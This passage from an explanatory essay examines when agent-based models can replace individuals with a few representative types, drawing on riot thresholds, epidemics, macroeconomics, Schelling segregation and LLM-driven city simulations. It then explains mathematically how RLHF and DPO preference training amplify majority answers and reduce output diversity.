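A separate type for superspreaders would recover much of the difference. If a fifth of cases infected 12 people each on average and the rest infected 0.75, the overall average would still be three, and 59 percent of outbreaks would die out. But researchers may not know whom to put in that type. In a review of methods for modelling such variation, Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and Getz note that SARS superspreaders shared no obvious attributes that would have identified them in advance. A modeller who sorts people by age and income will therefore group superspreaders with people who infect nobody.

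The modeller can still assign high infectiousness to a few members of each type at random. This is enough to estimate the chance that an outbreak dies out, but not to decide whom to vaccinate first. In the simulated New York, residents of the same type differed only by chance in how often they went to work, but they could have different households and workplaces, so some lasting variation in contacts remained.

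### Why early differences grow

In both the riot and the outbreak, a few people can decide whether the process continues, and replacing everyone with the average removes those few from the simulation. The person with threshold 1 is only 1 percent of the crowd, but the other 98 act only if that person does. A superspreader among the first five cases can start an epidemic, while one among the next five thousand would barely change it.

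The previous section showed that averages give the wrong total when responses do not rise in a straight line with opinion. Feedback makes this worse, since the wrong total becomes the starting point for the next step. Page (2012), in *Aggregation in agent-based models of economies*, gives a test for whether a modeller can do without the individuals. The modeller can update every agent and then add them up, or add them up first and then update the total. In symbols, the two must agree:

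A(G(x)) = H(A(x))

Here x lists the state of every agent, A adds up the states, G updates the agents, and H updates the total. Updating the agents and then adding up their states gives the same result as updating the total directly when, for example, everyone's demand for a product rises by the same amount with income. The results differ in Granovetter's crowds, because no rule that uses only the average threshold can give both 100 rioters and one.

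Page also shows how the test can fail when everyone follows the same rule. Five people stand in a circle, two doing 1 and three doing 0, and each person switches only if both neighbours are doing the opposite. If the two people doing 1 stand side by side, nobody ever switches. If one person doing 0 stands between them, both switch to 0 while the person between them switches to 1, then back to 0 at the next step. The total starts at two in both cases, but whether it stays there or falls to zero depends on where the two people stand.

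In a larger version, 49 people on a grid copy the majority of their four neighbours, and keep their current action if the neighbours are tied. In one run, Page started with 22 people taking action 1 and ended with 28, so following local majorities turned a minority into a majority. A model that kept only the starting total could not explain this, and neither could one that grouped people by age or income, unless it also recorded who was next to whom.

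### Do differences matter without a network?

Page observes that adding either diversity or a network to a model often changes the total only slightly, but that adding both tends to change it substantially. He states this as a general tendency and does not test it in the article. The riot example is a simple way to test it.

Suppose 100 people have thresholds for joining a riot that run from 0 to 99, or all have the average threshold of 49.5. In either case, they can see the whole crowd, or they can stand in a circle in random order and see only their two neighbours. In the circle, a threshold is the percentage of visible people who must be rioting before someone joins. Someone with a threshold of 50 or less joins when one neighbour does, and anyone with a higher threshold waits for both. With the original thresholds, the riot spreads from the instigator in each direction until it reaches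 someone with a threshold above 50, so on average one more person joins on each side.

| | Everyone sees the whole crowd | Each person sees two neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a threshold of 49.5 | 0 rioters | 0 rioters |
| Thresholds run from 0 to 99 | 100 rioters | 3 rioters on average |

The network has a very large effect when people differ and none when they are identical, which fits Page's observation. But diversity also matters without a restricted network, since it raises the number of rioters from 0 to 100 when everyone sees the whole crowd. A crowd in which everyone watches everyone could also be called a network, but then the observation would mean only that diversity matters when people affect one another. That is probably right but less useful to a modeller deciding what to include.

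Other models also count against a strict reading. The outbreak calculation has no network, yet variation in infectiousness still raises the chance of extinction from 6 to 76 percent. *Introducing preference heterogenity into a monocentric urban model* (Filatova, Parker and van der Veen) found that differences in how much people valued living near the centre were enough by themselves to make a simulated city with a single centre expand. The people in this model traded land with one another, however, so their choices were not independent. Page's own circle of five shows that the arrangement of neighbours can matter even when everyone follows the same rule.

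Research on COVID-19 gives better evidence that infectiousness and social contact matter in combination. *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* uses an agent-based model of people in a social network and argues that superspreading requires both high biological infectiousness and the social opportunity to infect others. A simulation would therefore underestimate superspreading if it gave everyone the same small number of contacts or made everyone equally infectious, even if it kept the variation in the other trait.

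Too little diversity can also cause dramatic outcomes. Page notes that simulated stock markets can crash because their traders are too alike. The number of types can also limit how many outcomes are possible. Under what he calls the rule of six, a model with two types of agent meeting in groups of three must settle on a single outcome, but with three types, more than one outcome is possible. The types here correspond to the actions agents can take, and the rule holds only under certain technical conditions, so survey researchers cannot use it to decide how many profiles they need. But it does mean that merging two types can remove a possible outcome, and the results would not show that it was missing.

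How close a population is to a tipping point seems to matter more than whether the model has a network. Granovetter added friendships to both of his original crowds by giving friends' behaviour more weight than strangers', and he varied the weight and the number of people each person knew. In his simplest example, a friend counts twice as much as a stranger. If everyone counted equally, someone with a threshold of 50 percent would not join when 48 of 100 people are rioting. But if that person has 20 friends in the crowd and 15 of them are rioting, the weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and the person joins.

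In the crowd that had stopped at one rioter, such friendships rarely raised the total above five or ten. The crowd in which all 100 had rioted now most often produced a single rioter, for most combinations of weight and number of acquaintances that he tried. The two crowds differ by one person's threshold, but the larger riot depended on each new rioter prompting the next, and almost any change in influence could interrupt that sequence.

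The same individual differences may have no effect when a crowd is far from a tipping point. If thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 5, a crowd of 100 will almost certainly contain nobody willing to start a riot. Replacing everyone with a single type whose threshold is 25 also produces no riot.

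## When are a few types enough?

In that last crowd, one type did as well as 100 different people because nobody was close to starting a riot. Similarly, in some models of whole economies, households differ enormously in wealth, yet someone who knows only the average can forecast the totals almost perfectly.

### One number for a whole economy

Krusell and Smith (1998), in *Income and Wealth Heterogeneity in the Macroeconomy*, modelled households whose earnings rise and fall at random. Households can save for a bad spell but cannot insure against one, and they can borrow only up to a limit. Lucky households therefore grow rich while unlucky ones run down their savings. The productivity of the whole economy also rises and falls over time.

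To decide how much to save, a household must predict wages and interest rates, which depend on how much everyone else saves. In principle, it would need to know how wealth is distributed across all other households. Krusell and Smith instead let households forecast from a few summary figures, then checked how accurate the forecasts were. Average wealth alone was almost enough, a result they called approximate aggregation. *When Inequality Matters for Macro and Macro Matters for Inequality* (Ahn, Kaplan and colleagues, 2017) reports that in the basic version of the model, economy-wide totals are virtually indistinguishable from those of an economy with one representative household.

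The reason lies in how people save. Suppose each of N households saves a fixed amount a plus the same fraction b of its wealth w. Their total savings are

Σ(a + b·wᵢ) = N·a + b·Σwᵢ

Only total wealth appears on the right side of the equation, so who owns it makes no difference. This passes Page's test, since the answer is the same whether we add up the households before or after calculating their saving.

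Poor households don't fit the formula because they spend more of each extra dollar, but they own too little to change total savings much. Suppose 100 households own $10 million. Eighty own 99 percent of it and save 95 cents of each dollar, while the other twenty own 1 percent and save 50 cents. If the poorer households' share doubles to 2 percent and total wealth stays the same, total savings fall by $45,000, or less than half of one percent.

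Many economists concluded that differences among households hardly matter for economy-wide totals. Ahn and colleagues quote Robert Lucas, who held this view but added that "for individual behavior and welfare, of course, heterogeneity is everything." Accurate forecasts based on average wealth are also weaker evidence for this view than they seem. If the poor's share of wealth always rises and falls with the average, the average will predict totals well even if changes in that share affect them too. A policy that moved wealth from rich to poor without changing the average would then make the forecasts worse.

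Markets can make differences in taste less important too. In *A snippet on representative agents*, John Q (2009) imagines that oranges cost twice as much as apples. Someone who loves oranges buys more of them, but only until one more orange is worth two apples to them. Everyone who buys both fruits therefore values an extra orange at two apples, so an average shopper can represent them. A reader objected that some people want only one of the fruits, and that the effect of extra oranges depends on who receives them. John Q replied that he meant only differences in taste. He thought differences were more likely to matter when they arose from risks people cannot insure against, or from belonging to different generations.

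### Households with no cash to spare

Suppose the government sends $1,000 to each of the 100 households in the savings example. The twenty poorer households spend $500 each and the other eighty spend $50 each, for a total of $14,000. A forecaster who assumed that everyone spends like the richer households would predict $5,000. The poorer households owned only 1 percent of the wealth, but they receive 20 percent of the payments, so their behaviour now has a large effect on the total.

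Standard models in the style of Krusell and Smith contain far too few households that spend most of any extra income. Ahn and colleagues therefore let households save in two ways, either in money that is easy to spend or in assets, such as a house, that earn more but cost money to sell. Some households, even wealthy ones, put all their savings into the second kind and spend their income as it arrives.

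Average wealth is no longer enough to predict the totals in this economy. When productivity jumps, total consumption rises more than it would with a representative household, but for a shorter time. When productivity starts to grow faster, consumption responds less at first and the effect lasts longer, because households without cash cannot spend future income in advance. Krusell and Smith had already seen a sign of this when they let preferences differ across households, which made the distribution of wealth more realistic. The totals then departed significantly from what the standard theory of saving predicts.

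Economists relied on the average partly because they lacked tools for solving models with varied households, which three economists quoted by Clement call the main reason. Those tools now exist. In a comparison published in 2010, the fastest method took about seven minutes to solve Krusell and Smith's model, while Ahn and colleagues needed about a quarter of a second. Kaplan and Violante (2018), in *Microeconomic Heterogeneity and Macroeconomic Shocks*, describe a family of models with varied households, which they say represent consumption much more accurately.

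A single average agent represents some economies better than others. Teglio (2020), in *On the typicality of the representative agent*, compared a textbook model of income and spending with a version containing many interacting households and firms. The textbook model was a poor approximation when firms differed in size or when people were not rational enough. Once he added capitalists, and with them income inequality, the textbook model failed even when people were rational. Redistributing income improved its predictions.

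### Segregation without differences in preference

A modeller who wants to explain a pattern rather than forecast a total may be better off giving everyone identical preferences. The economist Thomas Schelling showed this in a 1971 model of segregation. Households from two groups live on a grid with some empty squares. They all want the same minimum share of their neighbours, say 30 percent, to belong to their own group. Any household that falls short moves to another square.

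If every household wanted at least 30 percent of its neighbours to be from its own group, a thoroughly mixed city would satisfy everyone. If the two groups alternated like the squares of a chessboard, a household away from the edge would share a group with four of its eight neighbours. But when households start in random places, some have too few neighbours from their own group and leave. Each departure leaves nearby members of that group with fewer such neighbours, so they may leave too. In typical runs, households end up with about 70 percent of their neighbours from their own group.

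Identical preferences make Schelling's argument stronger, because a critic can't blame the segregation on a few bigots. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* describes identical agents more generally as a conservative test of whether a pattern appears even under simplified conditions. Schelling's model remains a standard test case. For example, *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) adds an agent that uses a language model and compares the share of satisfied agents over time with the share in the original.

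Schelling simplified households' preferences but still gave each household its own place on the grid. The result would disappear if a modeller replaced the two groups with their averages. The model shows only that mild preferences can be enough to segregate a city. To predict how segregated a particular city will become, a planner would need to know how much its residents' preferences differ.

### Asking a language model about each type

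The simulated New York is a test of types at the scale of a real city. Chopra and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so their results are a poor guide to what current models can do. But the method does not depend on the model. The researchers ask about each type M times and estimate its probability of saying yes as

p = (number of yes answers) / M

With K types and A kinds of decision, this takes K × A × M queries, however many residents there are.

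Chopra and colleagues tested the method by using their roughly 400 queries to simulate changes in the workforce and comparing the results with official figures for the city's five boroughs. The match improved when the prompts included information about the epidemic and stimulus payments as well as demographics. Even then, the simulated and official figures were positively correlated over time in only three boroughs, which are home to about 5 million people.

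They also compared three ways of forecasting infections and unemployment, allowing up to 300 queries per step. One used types, another used fixed rules without a language model, and the third asked the model about 300 individual agents and scaled the results up to the whole city. The figures below are average squared errors, so lower is better.

| Method | Agents simulated | Unemployment error | Infection error |
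|---|---|---|---|
| Types | 8.4 million | 24.6 | 95 |
| Fixed rules | 8.4 million | 41.1 | 2,915 |
| Individual queries | 300 | 57.0 | 4,312 |

Types did best on both measures. If the unemployment errors are in squared percentage points, as seems likely, the typical error was about 5 points with types and 7.5 with individual queries. That is a clear improvement, but 5 points is still a large error for an unemployment rate.

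The comparison does not show that asking about types is as good as asking about individuals, because Chopra and colleagues never ran a full population of individually queried agents. They ran only 300, each standing for 28,000 residents, so the simulations differed in population size as well as in how the model was queried. Chance heavily affects an epidemic among 300 people. Fixed rules also beat the individual queries, which suggests that population size explains much of the difference.

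Chopra and colleagues reply to the worry about lost variety by pointing out that the program draws each resident's decision separately. Chopra later repeated that this maintains heterogeneity. But with three queries per type, the estimated probability can only be 0, one third, two thirds or 1. Suppose each query has a 5 percent chance of returning yes. All three will return no about 86 percent of the time, and then none of the roughly 65,000 residents of that type will go to work. Most of the rest of the time, about a third of them will. The average over many weeks is right, but rare behaviour comes in bursts instead of occurring steadily among a few people.

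### Later tests against full populations

Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *APS*, ran the kind of comparison that the New York study lacked, in a different setting. They simulated 10,000 people, using profiles based on a large international survey, and described an imaginary chemical attack on a subway to them over eight rounds. In each round, a language model chose one of five responses for every person. Across the eight rounds, this took 80,000 queries. They then tried several methods that used only 15,500 queries each and compared the final round with that of the full simulation.

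One method sorted people into groups, asked about some members of each group, and gave everyone in the group the most common answer. The resulting distribution differed from the full simulation by 0.167, where 0 is a perfect match, and only 32 percent of people were given the right answer. Another method drew answers at random from those given within each group, which reduced the difference to 0.016 but still gave only 54 percent of people the right answer. Random draws can therefore closely reproduce the overall distribution while giving almost half the population the wrong answer.

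This supports part of Chopra and colleagues' reply, but Zheng and colleagues sampled each group more extensively. With about 14 groups, they could ask about roughly 140 different members of each in every round. They also set the model to avoid random variation in its answers, so the variety within a group came from differences among its members. Asking about one shared profile three times measures only how much the model's answer to that profile varies.

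In *Topology-Aware LLM-Driven Social Simulation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) let similar agents in a social network share one answer. This cut the text the model had to process by 43 to 93 percent, and overall trends in polarisation and disagreement stayed close to those in the full simulations. But in a network of 50 agents, only 32 percent had exactly the same history of opinions as in the full simulation.

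The choice of groups greatly affected the error. Xu and colleagues let two agents share an answer only if they were similar in all four of these respects: their position in the network, their current opinion, their resistance to changing it, and what they heard from their neighbours. The average error was 0.14, compared with 0.31 for k-means using the same information and 0.34 for random groups. Groups based only on network position or only on the agents' current state did worse than random ones. This suggests that similarity in one respect is a poor reason to treat people as interchangeable, which is a concern when people are grouped by demographics alone.

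Most of these results measure how closely a reduced simulation matches a full one that uses the same language model. When Xu and colleagues used real discussions on the Chinese platform Weibo, the version with shared answers eventually drifted away from the attitudes people had expressed. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) notes that language models tend to capture only a narrow range of human behaviour around the most common responses. Even a reduced simulation that matched the full one perfectly would have this limitation.

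The missing New York comparison would no longer be very expensive. Zheng and colleagues paid about $60 for 800,000 queries to a small model. At that price, one query for each of the 8.4 million residents would cost about $630.

### The same weekly totals from different people

Even with perfectly estimated probabilities, drawing each week's decisions separately leaves out lasting differences between people. Suppose half of a city isolates in any given week. This could be because everyone has a 50 percent chance of isolating each week, as they would in a single type. It could also be because half the residents are cautious and have a 90 percent chance, while the other half have a 10 percent chance. To see how this difference could affect an epidemic, suppose also that each week spent going out carries a 10 percent risk of infection.

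| | Everyone at 50% | Half at 90%, half at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate in an average week | 50% | 50% |
| Isolate again next week, among those isolating now | 50% | 82% |
| Never isolate in ten weeks | 0.1% | 17% |
| Catch the infection within ten weeks | 40% | 35% |

The weekly averages are identical, but in a city of 8.4 million, about 8,000 people never isolate in the first case and nearly 1.5 million never do in the second. An official trying to reach them would plan very differently in the two cases. The total number of infections also differs, because in the second case the risk falls repeatedly on the same people, and each person can have only one first infection.

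The New York simulation keeps some lasting differences between types, since the language model may consistently give older residents a higher chance of isolating than younger ones. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that their types may not always capture the variation a modeller wants.

A modeller could add lasting differences by giving each resident a personal probability at the start and keeping it fixed. Those probabilities are hard to choose because weekly totals cannot distinguish the two cities. Records that follow the same people for even two weeks could distinguish them. In the second city, 82 percent of those who isolate in the first week would isolate again the next week, compared with 50 percent in the first city.

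### Conditions under which types are safe

Types are safest when the goal is to estimate a total at one point in time and people's responses change gradually with whatever varies within a type. They are risky when a small error could set off a chain reaction, as in the riot, or when the result depends on what the same people do week after week.

Choosing types that match the policy also helps. Chopra and colleagues recommend types for large populations and policies that depend on demographic traits, and individual agents for small populations and personalised measures. If a payment depends on income and the types are income bands, everyone in a type receives about the same amount. This reduces the problem in Kirman's borrowing-limit example, where a policy affected only some of the people one agent represented. But the members of a type must also respond alike, and households with equal wealth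 may respond differently if some have no cash.

A small group can be better represented by a type of its own than by a random sample. If one person in a thousand belongs to the group, a random sample of 300 people has a 74 percent chance of including no one from it. A modeller who knows about the group can make sure it has a type.

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* suggests asking whether a research question would still be answerable if every agent were replaced by the population average. This test quickly identifies questions about tails or subgroups, where relying on a few types is risky. It is less reliable for questions about totals. For example, the number of rioters is a total, but the average threshold cannot predict it.

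To test whether a few types are enough, the modeller can give the members of each type a plausible range of behaviour, including lasting differences, and see whether the conclusion changes. If it stays the same across the ranges the evidence allows, the modeller can reasonably use the simpler version. Adding types until the result stops changing is not a reliable test. Granovetter's original crowd produces no rioters with five equal types, and still none with fifty.

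## Why does preference training favour majority answers?

To check whether a few types are enough, a modeller needs to know how much behaviour varies within each type. The modeller might estimate this by asking a language model the same question many times and counting the answers. The counts may differ greatly from the shares of people who hold each view, partly because of how developers train the model after it has learned to predict text.

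### From pairwise judgments to a trained model

The usual method of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe its steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train the model to imitate good example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. They then show human raters two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, because people often find it easier to compare answers than to write an ideal one. They use these choices to train a second program, the reward model, to score answers. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

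Suppose a user asks how a town should spend a budget surplus. One answer recommends a park and the other a tax cut, and 60 of 100 raters prefer the park. The reward model turns this split into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(park preferred) = e^r(park) / (e^r(park) + e^r(tax cut))

Here r is an answer's score. The odds of preferring the park are therefore e raised to the difference between the two scores. With a 60/40 split the odds are 1.5, so the park's score must be higher by the natural logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.41. With an 80/20 split the odds are 4 and the difference is about 1.39. Only the difference affects the prediction, so adding ten points to both scores would not change it.

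This step already loses information about the raters. The scores are the same whether 60 percent of raters firmly want the park or every rater is undecided and has a 60 percent chance of picking it, so the reward model cannot distinguish disagreement among raters from indecision.

If developers simply maximised the score, the language model would always recommend the park, even if only 51 of 100 raters preferred it. It might also drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. To prevent this, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is usually the version that came out of supervised fine-tuning. Training then tries to maximise

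average score − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where π stands for the new model's probabilities and π_ref for the starting model's. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

### How 60 percent becomes 98 percent

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) proved that a penalty for moving away from the starting model protects minority answers very little at the strengths developers use, even when the starting model gives those answers.

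With two answers, the proof takes only a few lines. Let q be the new model's probability of recommending the park, and suppose the starting model gave each answer a probability of one half. Training maximises

q·r(park) + (1 − q)·r(tax cut) − β[q ln(2q) + (1 − q) ln(2(1 − q))]

At the maximum, a small change in q makes no difference, which gives

r(park) − r(tax cut) = β ln(q / (1 − q))

The left side is the logarithm of the raters' odds, because that is how the reward model set the scores. If p is the share of raters who prefer the park, then

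q / (1 − q) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

The model's odds are the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. For the 60/40 split with β at 0.1, the model's odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1.

| Raters who prefer the park | Park answers at β = 1 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
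| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

A view that a fifth of raters prefer would therefore appear about once in a million answers. At β = 0.01, even a 51/49 split among raters would become 98/2 in the model's answers. The model would match the raters' split only at β = 1, but such a strong penalty would also preserve much of the behaviour that developers want to train away.

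The same result holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that learns from the comparisons without building a separate reward model. The result assumes that the scores reproduce the raters' split exactly, that the language model can represent any set of probabilities, and that training reaches its optimum. Real training usually stops earlier, so the table shows the direction in which training pushes a model, not measured results.

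Amplifying the majority answer is sometimes right. If each rater had an 80 percent chance of picking the correct answer to an arithmetic question, a model that gave that answer nearly every time would be better than one that gave it 80 percent of the time. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37 percent of comparisons in one widely used dataset, and that other researchers attribute much of this to random error. But the formula treats disagreement caused by error the same way as disagreement caused by different preferences, such as whether taxes should be lower.

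### What the starting model contributes

The starting model rarely gives two answers equal probabilities. If it doesn't, its own odds multiply the result:

new odds = starting odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

Xiao, Li and colleagues point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) that this bias remains even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer the park, but the starting model recommends it only 20 percent of the time. At β = 1, the trained model recommends it 27 percent of the time, so it still favours the answer most raters rejected. Bias inherited from the starting model can therefore work against the majority as well as the minority.

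Lowering β to 0.1 raises the park's share to 94 percent. Developers who use a single β therefore face a trade-off, because a weaker penalty reduces the starting model's influence but amplifies the majority more. If the starting model gives a view almost no probability, no ordinary reward will restore it. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a minority preference practically vanishes. They argue that stopping training early helps only partly, since the target itself is biased.

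Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and compared the starting model's probabilities for each answer. One answer was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. This is weaker evidence of lost opinions than it seems. They acknowledge that the gap may come from length, because every extra word makes a text less probable. A model can also express the same opinion in thousands of texts, so one improbable text doesn't make the opinion improbable.

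### Rewarding variety directly

Both problems arise because the penalty does two jobs at once. Written out, it is

KL(π, π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

H(π) is the entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more answers. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is higher when the model gives answers that are unlikely under the starting model. Lowering β gives the reward more influence, but it also shrinks the entropy bonus, which favours varied answers.

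Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy a weight of its own, α:

average score + α × H(π) − β × H(π, π_ref)

When the answers start with equal probabilities, the power in the earlier formula becomes 1/α. If developers then set α to 1, an 80/20 split stays at 80/20, even with β still at 0.1. A later section discusses whether proportional answers are desirable.

In practice, quality fell before the method reached proportional representation. Slocum and colleagues had the best results with α between β and 1. One of their illustrations sets α to twice β, which, with β at 0.1, would still turn a 60/40 split into 88/12 and an 80/20 split into 99.9/0.1. This setting may produce more varied stories, but it is far from representing the raters in proportion.

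More variety also lowered accuracy on tasks where one good attempt was enough. In tests on mathematics, ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, but Soft Preference Learning did better on hard problems when the model had many attempts. On the hardest grade-school problems, Soft Preference Learning needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128.

Xiao and colleagues tried an entropy bonus at full strength, with nothing tying the model to its starting version, and OPT-1.3B produced near-gibberish. Its perplexity, roughly the number of words it is choosing among at each step, was over 2,300, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Most possible strings of words are meaningless, and the bonus rewarded the model for spreading its probability over them. The effect on Llama-2-7B was much smaller, with a perplexity of 7.2 instead of 5.5.

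They then limited the bonus to answers that are reasonably likely under the starting model. This restored readable text and reduced the mismatch between the language model's preferences and the reward model's by 29 percent in Llama and 41 percent in OPT. But which answers qualify again depends on the starting model, so the bonus does not protect a view that the starting model hardly ever expresses.

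### When raters disagree for good reasons

An entropy bonus can preserve a split only if the reward model records it. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters disagreed on 39 percent of pairs in one dataset and 24 percent in the other. In samples of the disputed pairs, errors in the answers were a factor in only 14 and 24 percent of cases. The most common factor was length, followed by others such as formatting and ambiguous prompts. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how an answer was written, and the study provides less evidence about people with unusual political views.

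Developers commonly replace the raters' votes with the majority's choice before training the reward model. A 60/40 split then looks the same as a unanimous vote, which is worse than the derivation assumed. Zhang and colleagues trained one such model to predict ratings on a five-point scale, and it scored strong disagreements more like clear wins than like ties. The average gap between the two answers' scores was 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite answers, and 0.86 when most called a tie.

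Training on every vote did not solve this. Given one divided pair and one agreed pair, the usual reward models picked out the divided pair slightly less than half the time. Zhang and colleagues did better with reward models that predict a spread of scores for each answer. Their best versions picked the divided pair 62 percent of the time in one dataset and 65 percent in the other. Developers could use this weak signal to set aside some divisive pairs, but not to decide how the language model should answer.

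Forcing raters to pick a winner can also hide agreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants, three per prompt, to judge whether each of three answers was acceptable. On 79 percent of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers, so choosing one winner would discard another that most raters accepted. For instance, someone could date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

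The 79 percent figure alone does not show that the answers reflect distinct cultural perspectives. Participants accepted 65 percent of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved answers. The study is still good evidence that people often accept several answers to the same prompt.

### One reward for groups that want opposite things

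Suppose 80 raters always want the park and 20 always want the tax cut. A single set of scores ranks the answers correctly for everyone in the majority and wrongly for everyone in the minority. An entropy bonus doesn't change this. Even a model that recommended each option exactly in proportion to its support would recommend the park to tax-cut supporters 80 percent of the time and the tax cut to park supporters 20 percent of the time.

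Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved what they call an impossibility result for training with a single reward. The gap between the pooled reward and the reward that would suit group u is at least proportional to

ε × (1 − η(u))

where η(u) is the group's share of the feedback and ε measures how much more its preferences differ from those of a comparison group than any other group's do. The guaranteed loss is therefore largest for small, distinctive groups. In clustering, a small group can get its own type if it is far enough from the others. With a single reward there is no other type to get, so being different only makes the loss worse.

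To test this, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play raters from two groups with different preferences, then trained one reward model on their combined choices. The table shows how often the reward model correctly predicted each group's choices.

| Ratio of larger to smaller group | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

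Most of the damage occurred by the time the ratio of majority to minority raters reached 2:1. At that point, predictions for the minority, a third of the raters, were no better than chance.

MaxMin-RLHF trains a separate reward model for each group to keep the majority's preferences from dominating. Each step of training then adjusts the language model in favour of the group whose average reward is lowest. In one test, 80 percent of simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20 percent wanted short ones. Training with a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones.

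The park and the tax cut are harder to reconcile. If both groups care equally about getting their way, and we ignore the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the method would recommend each answer half the time, whether the minority was 20 percent of raters or 1 percent. Some readers will think this is fair, and others will think it gives a tiny group far too much influence.

The measured loss to the majority was small. In one comparison, GPT-4 preferred the MaxMin model's answers to those of the original model 57.5 percent of the time when judging by the larger group's standards and 60 percent by the smaller group's. For a model trained with a single reward at a ratio of 10:1, the figures were 55 and 45 percent. But the test had only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 also simulated the raters.

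Deciding which group is worst off is a less obvious difficulty. Liu and colleagues explain that comparisons reveal only differences between scores. A group's reward model would fit its choices equally well if every score were ten points higher, but the group could then look well served. Developers must therefore choose a common scale, and that choice can determine whom the method helps.

The method also needs a list of groups. If the raters' groups are unknown, the program assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits the reward models, and repeats. These are essentially the two steps of k-means, and the developer again chooses the number of groups. In Chakraborty and colleagues' test, the program looked for two groups, there were two, and it sorted every rater correctly. If there had been a third group, the program would have merged it with one of the others,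 and the rule about the worst-off group would not have protected it separately.

Groups are not always easy to find. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) used k-means to sort 60 simulated raters into three groups. The match with the true groups was only 0.44 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Using a separate reward for each group still raised overall accuracy from 47 to 68 percent. But the true groups were all the same size, which suits k-means, so the experiment is weak evidence of whether the approach would find a small minority.

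### Where diversity fell in Olmo 3

The formulas describe where preference training would lead if nothing else affected the model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured what happened in Olmo 3, an open family of language models whose developers released a version from every stage of training. The study compared three lineages that began with the same base model, the text predictor before post-training, on 15 tasks that included mathematics, programming, summaries, stories and contested questions.

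The table shows how much of the base model's diversity remained after each stage, averaged over the tasks. Diversity here is the average distance between 16 answers to the same prompt, with each answer turned into a list of numbers representing its meaning.

| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
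| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | 93% |

The Think models, which reason step by step before answering, lost 62 percent of the base model's diversity during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preference comparisons. This fine-tuning trained them to imitate about 2.3 million examples written by two other AI models. The Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think model, but their fine-tuning used examples from more sources, and they recovered some of the lost diversity. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then removed much of what they had recovered.

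Preference training is therefore not the only cause of narrowing, and in the Think lineage it was a minor one. The lineages differed in several ways, so the comparison cannot prove that having only two teachers caused the early fall. It isn't a clean test of the 1/β result either, since some of the Instruct lineage's preference pairs came from a GPT judge rather than people.

The reinforcement learning stage used no penalty for moving away from the starting model, which amounts to setting β to zero. Under the formula, all the probability would then go to the highest-scoring answers, but the Think models became slightly more varied. One likely reason is that this stage rewarded answers that a program could check, so many different correct answers could earn the same score. Training also stops long before it reaches an optimum.

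Karouzos and colleagues tested the common objection that diversity falls only because training removes wrong answers, which would do no harm. They measured diversity among the correct answers alone, on six tasks with checkable answers. If training had only removed errors, that diversity would have stayed the same.

| Task | Share of the fall due to narrowing among correct answers | Share due to removing wrong answers |
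|---|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions | 83% | 17% |
| Mathematics (three tests) | 57–64% | 36–43% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 38% | 62% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | Under 10% | Over 90% |

The objection is nearly right for HumanEval but mostly wrong for instruction following. Even on HumanEval, the Think model's correct solutions were similar by a measure of program structure, so comparing meanings may miss some of the narrowing. Quality also improved. On grade-school mathematics, a single answer from the base model was right 56 percent of the time, and one from the final Think model was right 93 percent of the time.

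Diversity fell more steeply on contested questions, which matter more for minority views. On prompts from PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes disputed topics, it fell by 78 percent in both the Think and Instruct lineages. In the Instruct lineage, it had fallen by 65 percent before DPO began.

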